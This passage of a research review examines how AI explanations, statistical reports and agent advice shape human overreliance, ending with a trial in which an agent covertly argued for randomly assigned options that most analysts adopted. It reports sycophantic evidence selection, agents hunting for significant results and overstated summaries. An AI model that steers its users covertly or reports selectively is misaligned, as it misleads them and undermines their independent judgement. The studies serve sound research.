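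Short explanations made readers more confident than answers without reasons, and long ones made them more confident still. To test whether the extra text was informative, the researchers calculated how often readers gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the nine-word statements, so the additional reasons did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

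The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than their explanations. In the first experiment, which used ordinary explanations, those probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for readers' estimates. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers more accurately. A plain "I am not sure" can therefore be more useful than additional reasons, provided the model expresses doubt when doubt is warranted.

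Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between one paragraph of reasoning and three, which seems to conflict with the result from Steyvers and colleagues. But Chen's team counted decisions to hire or reject, whereas Steyvers's team asked for probabilities. A longer explanation might raise someone's confidence from 70% to 80% without changing their decision.

### Evidence one click away

An explanation may do less harm if readers can easily compare it with the evidence. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people who each assessed eight factual claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page with a click.

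One group saw no further explanation, a second saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the AI's level of certainty. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarized specific parts of the evidence. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
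| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but they did lead fewer people to open all the evidence. That might be efficient, since a good explanation can make the second document unnecessary. It could also be dangerous if the AI quotes selectively, because a reader who opens only one document may miss evidence that contradicts the explanation.

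The evidence seems to have made people more careful. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least some of it, and participants said they had used it in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other information. Some reported finding errors in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the evidence was behind links to other websites, and only 10% to 28% of people clicked.

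The experiment also made caution easy in other ways. Participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any, and they received the same payment whatever they chose. They also had only a few documents, which the researchers told them to treat as reasonably reliable. Without named sources, some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility.

Evidence does not guarantee good calibration either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved passages were more confident than those who used an AI's explanations, including when they were wrong.

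### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Before chatbots became common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in experiments with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words or phrases. For the law school questions, a researcher wrote short arguments for the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

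On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. With highlights added to explain the answer, accuracy was 88%. Across the tasks, explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognize those mistakes unaided, and seeing them may have taught participants to rely on the AI less.

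*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If following an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully. A useful explanation has to make checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

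In one study, participants solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI that chose the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path crossed a wall. The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. Solving a maze that size is slow, and following the highlighted path until it hits a wall is much easier.

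In further experiments, the researchers varied the explanation and the payment. Written directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same path but are harder to check, because the reader must trace each step on the maze. People overrelied less when correct answers earned more money and when explanations were easier to check, which reduced the effort needed to avoid errors. This matches the tradeoff in the model by Holstein and colleagues, in which a person may accept a less accurate AI's answer to avoid effort.

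*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the many disappointing results in studies of explanations.

Some text from language models does pass this test. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts, and the reasoning averaged about four steps. With a plain step-by-step explanation, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of the correct explanations.

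People did much worse with the format they most often preferred, a plan followed by its execution. They located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct explanations. These percentages are imprecise because they come from at most 50 readings per format. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, which makes people more alert than they are when they ask a chatbot for help.

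### Should users see a model's reasons?

Lack and colleagues argue that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. They draw on philosophy, psychology and earlier studies, and offer no new experiment. They observe that a chain of thought looks like human deliberation, which encourages users to see the system as a thinker. That alone would not make people defer to it, since people constantly ignore each other's reasoning. Deference becomes likely when users also believe the system is more objective, knowledgeable or intelligent than they are. They may then treat its text as an expert's reasons and stop weighing the evidence themselves.

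Lack and colleagues think faithful explanations would not solve this problem. A model could accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer, and the user could still find the description convincing. They say there is no evidence that such explanations help people reject wrong answers, and they cite a study in which specific explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

They would rather justify reliance on an AI the way doctors justify using a drug. Doctors may not know exactly how a drug works, but trials can show that it helps a particular group of patients. A hospital should likewise ask whether an AI improves results and which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong, rather than whether it can explain its answers plausibly. This is a good argument against treating fluent reasons as proof of reliability. But a doctor cannot tell from an average success rate whether the AI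 is wrong about the patient in front of them, and can sometimes tell from an explanation that can be checked.

The maze experiments are direct evidence that an explanation can help people reject wrong answers even when it is not faithful. The AI was simulated and the researchers drew its paths, so the highlighted line did not record any model's reasoning. It helped because people could compare it with the walls. A user checking an arithmetic answer only needs to know whether the displayed steps are correct, while someone investigating how the model works needs to know whether it followed them.

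Lack and colleagues do not discuss these experiments, which used colored lines and written directions instead of a language model's prose. The favorable evidence on language models is narrower. Lim and colleagues studied short reasoning with planted errors. Warren and colleagues studied explanations tied to nearby documents and found that the explanations did no detectable harm but did not significantly reduce overreliance.

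The evidence against showing reasons mostly concerns text written to support an answer, such as the arguments in Bansal and colleagues' law school questions and the rewritten summaries in the hiring experiment. Only Palod and colleagues compared a raw chain of thought with no explanation, and the chain slightly improved people's judgements. The case against showing raw chains is therefore weaker than the case against showing polished summaries, although many users see summaries.

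Lack and colleagues are more moderate in their conclusion than in their opening summary. They recommend caution in general and limits on displayed reasoning where the stakes are high. Such limits are sensible for medical or hiring decisions in which the reader cannot easily test the argument. Applied to every task, they would also remove explanations that let people find a mistake in seconds.

Making an explanation easy to check is still not enough if the mistake is an omission. A wrong path through a maze has to cross a wall, so anyone who follows it far enough will see the error. But the hiring manager can verify every statement in the AI's argument and still reject the best candidate because the argument left out the decisive fact.

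## A statistical report: how weak evidence comes to look decisive

A statistical report can omit the decisive fact in the same way, even when every number in it is correct. Lydia Ashton's working paper *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) describes a health plan that wants to know whether a care management program has reduced its members' medical costs. The plan's analysts ask an AI assistant to "run a diff-in-diff" on claims data, the records of what the plan paid for members' care. The assistant returns a statistically significant saving with narrow confidence intervals, and the team presents this as evidence that the program pays for itself.

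Ashton used AI to help develop this composite example from her applied experience. It explains how such an error can happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

### The health plan's estimate

Difference-in-differences estimates a program's effect by comparing how costs changed for people in the program with how they changed for people outside it. With invented figures for the monthly cost per member, the calculation looks like this:

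| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program members | $400 | $420 | +$20 |
| Comparison group | $380 | $430 | +$50 |

The estimated effect is $20 − $50 = −$30, a saving of $30 per member per month. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the extra $20 that program members cost at the start. It also removes the effect of anything that raises both groups' costs equally, such as higher drug prices.

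The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without the program, its members' costs would also have risen by $50. They would then have reached $450, so the actual $420 would be a saving of $30. Nobody can observe the $450, because these members joined the program. Analysts can only look for indirect support, mainly by plotting both groups' earlier costs to see whether they moved together.

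The health plan has data from only two periods before the program, so each group has just one earlier change to compare. If costs rose by $10 in both groups, the groups might share a trend, or they might have matched by chance. Ashton calls the assumption untestable with so little history, which is slightly too strong. A large gap between the two changes would still be a warning, though a match would provide very little support. Even a long run of matching changes could not rule out a difference that began when the program did.

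Such a difference is plausible because the comparison group came from another product line, with different rules for deciding which claims to pay. Suppose that line began covering more hospital charges in the year the program started, which added $30 to its recorded costs. Without that change, its costs would have risen by $20, the same as the program members' costs, and the estimated saving would have been zero. But the software has only the totals, so it would report a saving of $30.

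A vendor had also added up the individual claims into one total per member per month before the team received them. This would distort a comparison of averages if the two product lines followed different rules, for instance if one dated a claim by the day of treatment and the other by the day of payment. The team could not detect such a difference from the monthly totals.

The confidence interval measures how much the estimate would vary if chance had put different members in the data. It assumes that the comparison is sound, so a narrow interval is not evidence that it is. Suppose the interval runs from a saving of $22 to $38. With four times as many members, it would shrink to roughly $26 to $34 and still exclude the true saving, which is zero.

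Likelihood ratios show how much evidence the team has lost. Suppose a sound study would find a significant saving for 80% of programs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. A significant result would have a likelihood ratio of 32 and would raise a 50% belief that a program works to 97%. If differences in claims rules produce a significant "saving" for 90% of programs that work and 60% of those that don't, the ratio is 1.5 and the belief should rise only to 60%, even though the two reports could look identical.

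### A method that does not fit the data

Ashton calls this failure method-data mismatch. The arithmetic is right, but the data do not meet the conditions needed for the result to answer the question. In another of her examples, a state education agency finds that reading scores rose after a new teaching program, but the state had also changed its reading test that year. Besides suggesting a false benefit, mismatch can hide a problem. A merged company finds no pay gap after matching employees by job title, although the same title meant different work in the two original companies.

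Analysts made these mistakes long before AI. Ashton argues that writing the code used to force them to think about a method's assumptions, at least briefly, and that AI now lets anyone who knows a method's name run it. She does not measure whether this has made mismatches more common.

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written analyses run without error but fail to give a correct answer. In *CausalVerify*, they gave seven models 100 simulated datasets, 30 of them for difference-in-differences. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 50% of a reference estimate from the same data. Of the 426 programs that ran without error, 40 gave a wrong estimate and 26 gave no usable one, for a total of 66 failures (15.5%).

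The models behind that average differed widely. Kimi wrote 35 of the 66 failed programs, while 98% of the working programs from Claude Sonnet passed. The 50% tolerance was also generous. With a 10% tolerance, the failure rate was 27.2%.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models the correct study design and its technical conventions. The share of analyses that recovered both the estimate and its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, rose from 15.0% to 51.5%. Choosing the design was therefore much of the difficulty, but nearly half the analyses still failed. On an early test task, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, about three and a half times too large, so a second AI's agreement may add little evidence.

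These datasets all suited one of the methods in the benchmark, so the results do not show whether a model would warn a health plan that its data cannot support the method. Balani and Panda (2026) came closer to testing this in *Reporting Under Pressure*, where they gave a model summaries of results and asked it to explain them. In one summary, an apparent effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for response length. The model interpreted this result correctly in all 120 reports, including those where the instructions demanded the most positive reading possible.

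A model can evidently recognize an invalid result when the material it is given contains a sign of the problem. The health plan's assistant had no such sign in the file. The facts it needed were in documents about claims rules and data processing that nobody had given it.

### Confidence laundering

Ashton calls the next failure "confidence laundering", in which weak evidence gains credibility from being formatted like a rigorous analysis. She uses "confidence" to mean the trust an audience places in a document, not a probability estimate.

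She compares two presentations of the same data. In one, the analyst shows a table of average costs before and after the program, and the audience can see that it only describes what happened. In the other, the AI supplies a regression coefficient, standard errors, p-values, a chart of subgroup effects and a paragraph reporting "statistically significant reductions in total cost of care". Anyone can find the $30 saving from the table of averages with three subtractions. The regression can add a measure of chance variation, but it can't make the comparison group suitable.

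Some of the extra material seems to test the result but doesn't test its weak point. An AI might show that the saving persists under a different mathematical form of the model, while nobody has plotted the earlier trends. The board sees that the estimate passed several checks and may reasonably, but wrongly, treat it as stronger.

Confidence laundering can happen without misconduct or p-hacking, which is trying many analyses and reporting the most favorable one. The health plan could run a single analysis, sincerely believe in it and still mislead its board.

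Ashton cites research on overconfident language in AI output, but she has no experiment in which people judge the same weak evidence in both a plain and a polished format. The closest measured results are about wording. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* describes an earlier experiment in which 300 clinicians read summaries of cancer trials. They rated a treatment as more beneficial when the summary had "spin", meaning it presented the findings more favorably than the results justified. The 97% figure in the review's title also shows that people write misleading summaries without AI.

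An AI can change a report's conclusion without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, which write and run their own analysis programs, to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Given neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When told to select results that supported the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 90% of runs, although the estimates as a whole were essentially unchanged. The agent had mostly dropped the rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis. Because the researchers explicitly asked for supportive results, the 90% figure shows what a motivated user can obtain rather than what the agent does by default.

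### Unrecorded attempts

Ashton's third failure is invisible forking, her term for trying several versions of an analysis without leaving a record. Statisticians call each version a specification. In her example, an insurer's analyst wants to know whether a new approval requirement has reduced unnecessary medical imaging, and makes a series of changes with an AI assistant:

| Specification | Estimated reduction | p-value |
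|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after comparison | 3% | not significant |
| Adjusted for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| Emergency imaging also excluded | 7% | 0.03 |
| Only continuously enrolled members | 9% | 0.01 |

The team reports only the last result. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and analysts commonly call a result significant when it is below 0.05. That gives one test a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is:

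1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Real specifications reuse most of the same data, so they are not independent, and this usually lowers the figure. If all 20 were practically identical, it would be close to 5%. For four independent tests it would be about 19%, so the insurer's four overlapping ones probably carried a smaller risk.

Each step in the example also has a defensible reason. Leaving out emergency departments makes sense, for instance, because the approval requirement did not apply to them. But the analyst might never have thought of this if the first result had been significant. A reader who knew about all four attempts could correct for them by multiplying the p-value by four to get 0.04, but without a record, the reader doesn't know a correction is needed.

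Ashton gives three reasons to expect more of this with AI. Each new specification takes seconds instead of hours, the assistant does not remind the analyst of earlier attempts, and a conversation makes each attempt feel like progress towards the right answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a report on AI help with online product experiments, quotes a user who asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". It also notes that analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches but no longer does.

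*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) provides evidence that AI agents search for significant results when invited to. The data came from simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect, and covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. Four leading agents were asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and could choose the outcome, participants and specification. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result least often, 54% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%.

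Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time, so the higher rates suggest that some agents also searched through subgroups or specifications. But the request to find something compelling encouraged searching, and human analysts, who were not tested, might have done much the same.

An agent, unlike a person, can repeat the work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to detect selection. They rerun the agent on many random portions of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If *a* is how often it does so where that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and *b* is how often it does so elsewhere, then:

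corrected p = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose the original p-value is 0.03 and the agent chooses the analysis 60% of the time on favorable portions but 25% of the time on others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.07, and the result is no longer significant. If the agent chose the analysis equally often on both, the p-value would stay at 0.03. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently kept the same specification.

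This correction would not help the imaging team because it requires instructions that do not depend on the results. The analyst revised the request after seeing each estimate, and rerunning the AI cannot reproduce the analyst's part in the selection.

Trying many specifications is not harmful in itself. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with about 16 for each human team. More than three-quarters of Claude Code's estimates were compatible with no effect. Someone who saw all the estimates would have understood the uncertainty better than someone who saw only one.

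An AI may also disclose that it made many comparisons and still overstate the strongest result. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. It said it had compared all the variables with each other, then presented the strongest result, a link between education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019), as a clear pattern. Ten variables, for example, would form 45 pairs. If the 45 comparisons were independent and there were no real relationships, the lowest p-value would be 0.019 or less about 58% of the time.

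### Summaries that drop the limits of a study

Evidence can also look stronger after an AI summarizes it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about the people in a study into statements about people in general, changed past-tense results to the present tense, or turned findings into recommendations.

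One original text reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. A doctor reading the summary would not learn that the trial lasted half a year, or that it compared dulaglutide with a placebo, not another drug.

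Six of the ten models made significantly more broad claims than the abstracts they summarized. For full medical articles, the odds of a summary containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for experts summarizing the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

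Asking models for accuracy usually led to more broad claims in their summaries. When the researchers simply asked DeepSeek to summarize 100 medical abstracts, broad claims appeared in 26 more summaries than abstracts. When they told it not to introduce inaccuracies, the excess rose to 67. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the excess fell from 11 to 4.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current systems. The measure also depends partly on grammar, since changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as a broader claim whether or not it would mislead anyone. The researchers did not test how much readers' beliefs changed.

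A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic statements such as "the treatment reduces pain". It raises the possibility that models overuse such statements because they overestimate their credibility. It also warns that models may not correct for the scarcity of published null results when combining several papers.

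### Evidence chosen to agree

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want, can make people overconfident even when the model says nothing false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers rising by two". The AI then offers 8-10-12 as another example that follows the rule.

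If the actual rule is "any three even numbers" and the AI picks at random from the even numbers up to 20, there are 1,000 possible sequences, and only eight fit the user's guess that the numbers rise by two. A sequence like 8-10-12 is therefore 125 times as probable under the guess as under the actual rule, which is very strong evidence for the guess. But if the AI chose the sequence because it fit the guess, the user would have seen something like it under either rule, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A perfectly rational user who doesn't know how the AI chose would still become much more confident in the guess.

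Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, such exchanges bring rational users no closer to the truth. Suppose the first evidence leaves everyone 60% sure of rule A and 40% sure of rule B, and users propose the two rules in those proportions. After seeing many examples that fit the rule they proposed, about 60% of users will be nearly certain of A and 40% nearly certain of B, so the average confidence in A will still be about 60%.

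They tested this with 557 people, who saw 2-4-6 and then received further examples from GPT-5.1. The actual rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the AI's examples were chosen | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
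| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot with no special instructions produced about the same results as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, but its users became only slightly more confident. The contrast with the random group is large because random examples destroyed most people's confidence in a wrong guess, while the ordinary chatbot left that confidence intact. The task was abstract, with nothing at stake, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating.

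In the health plan, an analyst might similarly ask whether the data meet the method's assumptions and get a list of true reasons to think so. Ashton argues that this will happen because the question signals which answer the analyst wants. The evidence on statistical reports is more mixed. When Balani and Panda asked for the strongest positive case, the model did not exaggerate effects. Given a study too small to settle the question, it instead claimed too confidently in all 30 reports that there was no effect. When they asked for brutal criticism of a real and consistent effect, it wrongly cast doubt on the result in 29 of 30 reports. A language model scored the reports, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a request for harsh criticism is clearly not a neutral check.

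Estimates of how common sycophancy is may not count selective evidence. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance. Anthropic's classifier looked for signs such as unearned praise and an unwillingness to push back. An AI that offers only supporting examples, all of them true, might show none of these signs.

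### How a guess becomes a premise

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, argue that long conversations with AI make people more likely to lose track of where information came from. A researcher offers a tentative idea, the AI elaborates on it, and the researcher includes the elaboration in the next request as though it were established. Eventually a published finding, the researcher's interpretation and the AI's suggestion merge into one explanation.

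In the health plan, an analyst might ask whether the two product lines are similar enough to compare. The AI replies that they are probably comparable, since both serve working adults. The analyst then asks it to draft the methods section "given that the groups are comparable", and the final report states that the program used a comparable control group. Nobody has checked the claim along the way. A reader might count the methods section as separate support for the result, as the reader of the supplier memo counted one letter three times.

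Celik and Al-Hashimi offer this as an argument and do not measure how often it happens. The experiments they cite on agreeable AI concern personal advice, not research. Ashton provides one real case of lost provenance, though she does not trace it to a chatbot. Industry reports repeat the claim that language models are "34% more likely" to use words such as "definitely" when they are wrong, and attribute it to MIT research. Ashton followed the citations back to a web page that gives no source.

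Readers seldom have the information to trace an AI's contribution themselves. Ashton cites He and Bu, who studied 5.2 million papers and found that only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 explicitly disclosed using AI, although 70% of the journals had a policy on it. Many authors may have had nothing to disclose, so the figure doesn't measure how often they concealed AI use.

### Whether AI makes these failures more common

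Ashton argues that AI makes these failures more frequent, harder to see and more persuasive, though she does not claim that any of them began with AI. They are already common among human analysts. When 73 research teams tested the immigration hypothesis on the same data without AI agents, the share of their results that supported it explained only about a third of the variation in their written conclusions, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) calls it "genuinely uncertain" whether language models improve or undermine the reliability of analysis.

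More people are certainly in a position to make these mistakes with AI. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents. To find out whether mistakes have become more frequent, researchers could randomly assign analysts to work with or without AI on datasets with known defects, such as a comparison group from a different source. They would count how often each group made a causal claim the data could not support.

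They would also have to count how many analyses each group completed. Suppose a team without AI produces 20 reports a year, six of them unsound. With AI, it produces 100, 15 of them unsound. The error rate has halved, from 30% to 15%, but managers now receive more than twice as many unsound reports.

Testing how much the presentation persuades readers would require a separate experiment. One group would read the weak evidence in a plain table, another would read the same evidence in a polished AI report, and both would estimate the chance that the program saved money. If the report led to higher estimates without adding relevant information, that would be direct evidence of confidence laundering. A third group should read a polished report by a human analyst, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of AI.

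Unrecorded specifications may be the easiest of the failures to measure, because coding agents write programs and can leave session logs. The team that reported on product experiments now audits completed sessions for searches across outcomes, and for exclusions added or tests extended after someone has seen the results. Those audits could show how often people do these things with AI, but showing an increase would require comparable records from analysts working without it, which rarely exist.

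Ashton plans a companion study that will give AI models well-known datasets, some with deliberate violations of a method's assumptions. It will examine whether the models' reports distinguish valid analyses from invalid ones, which would test her claim that AI describes both in the same confident language. The study could not show whether the failures have become more common, because the plan includes no analysts working without AI.

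## Analysts whose AI agent was assigned an opinion

The health plan's analysts relied on a comparison that their data could not support. Even without such a mistake, an analysis can depend on judgement calls, where the evidence supports more than one option. Researchers cannot measure overreliance on AI in these cases by counting errors, because neither option is wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) avoided this problem by assigning an AI agent's opinions at random. If people's choices follow random assignments they don't know about, the agent must have influenced them.

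Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces its trial by noting that employers often assume an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions. Anthropic's usage data seemed to support this. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. But a model attributed each decision to the person or to Claude by reading transcripts. A person who accepts the agent's proposal has in some sense made the decision, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how many of those choices people would have made without the agent's advice.

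### A farm program and its judgement calls

The trial's 50 participants practice causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a program or treatment. They acted as lead analysts for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidized advisory service. About 40% of members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. It set a threshold of a 3% to 4% rise in productivity but did not define productivity.

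The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that all the analysts had passed a test of causal inference and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to the German AI news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Each analyst had to make four choices about method before making a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favored:

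| Choice | First option | Second option | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

These options can give different results because they weight farms differently. Suppose two small farms that produce 100 tonnes each raise their productivity by 6%, while a large farm that produces 800 tonnes raises its by 1%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is (6 + 6 + 1) / 3, or about 4.3%. Weighted by production, it is (0.1 × 6) + (0.1 × 6) + (0.8 × 1) = 2%. The board's threshold lies between these two figures. A board that wants to help its typical member should prefer equal weighting, and one that wants a larger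 total harvest should prefer weighting by production.

The choice of farms can matter just as much. If the enrolled farms gained 5% but the other 60% of members would gain only 1%, the estimate is 5% for enrolled farms and (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.6% for all members. The 5% figure describes what the service has done so far. The 2.6% figure is a better guide to extending the service to all members, but it relies on a guess about farms that have never used it.

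The choice of comparison depends on which assumption the analyst finds easier to believe. Difference-in-differences requires parallel trends. Comparing the productivity levels of enrolled and other farms requires adjusting for every important difference between them. An energetic farmer, for instance, might be both more productive and more likely to enroll.

Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. For each decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat this "lean" as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

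### How often analysts followed the agent

Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the method decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Some of those matches were coincidences, since an analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with a coin flip half the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore also compared how often people chose the same option when the agent favored it and when the agent opposed it:

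86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its lean determined about 72% of the decisions. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent favored. Half of these happened to match its lean, and adding them to the 72% gives the 86%.

The agent influenced even some analysts who had already expressed a preference. In the 38 cases where the analyst expressed a preference before the agent did, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few cases, but the gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

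One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent coded the plan, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. According to 新智元, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

The technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on analysts. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between juniors and seniors, so experience may still have helped. But it probably helps less here than it did with mammograms or brain scans, because an experienced radiologist can recognize a wrong diagnosis, whereas the agent in this trial recommended options that a competent analyst might well have chosen.

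### From method choices to the recommendation

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. When the agent favored extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favored discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence was weaker still (p = 0.110). With about 25 analysts on each side, the trial could have missed real effects of this size.

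The agent had less room to influence the recommendation at this stage. Once an analyst had an estimate of 2% or 5%, the board's threshold of 3% to 4% largely determined the recommendation, and the agent's earlier opinions had already affected the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four method decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

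The 82% is less reliable than the 86% because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, which leaves about three analysts for each, and because researchers often choose exploratory analyses after seeing some of the data. Still, the 82% has a straightforward explanation. According to 新智元, each method choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the threshold. A manager who checked only whether the analyst had accepted the agent's final recommendation would therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

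### How analysts explained their decisions

After the task, when the analysts could no longer see their conversation with the agent, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Most remembered their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned.

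The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it appears, because most people who were asked why they measured yield per hectare would give a reason for using that measure rather than say where they heard it. The analysts might have readily credited the agent if the researchers had asked about it directly.

The analysts also rated whose recommendation it was, and 52% called it more their own than the agent's. They may have been right, since they had read the brief, supervised the work and written the report, and the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was uncertain. But the rating would mislead a manager who took it to mean that the analyst would have reached the same conclusion alone. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

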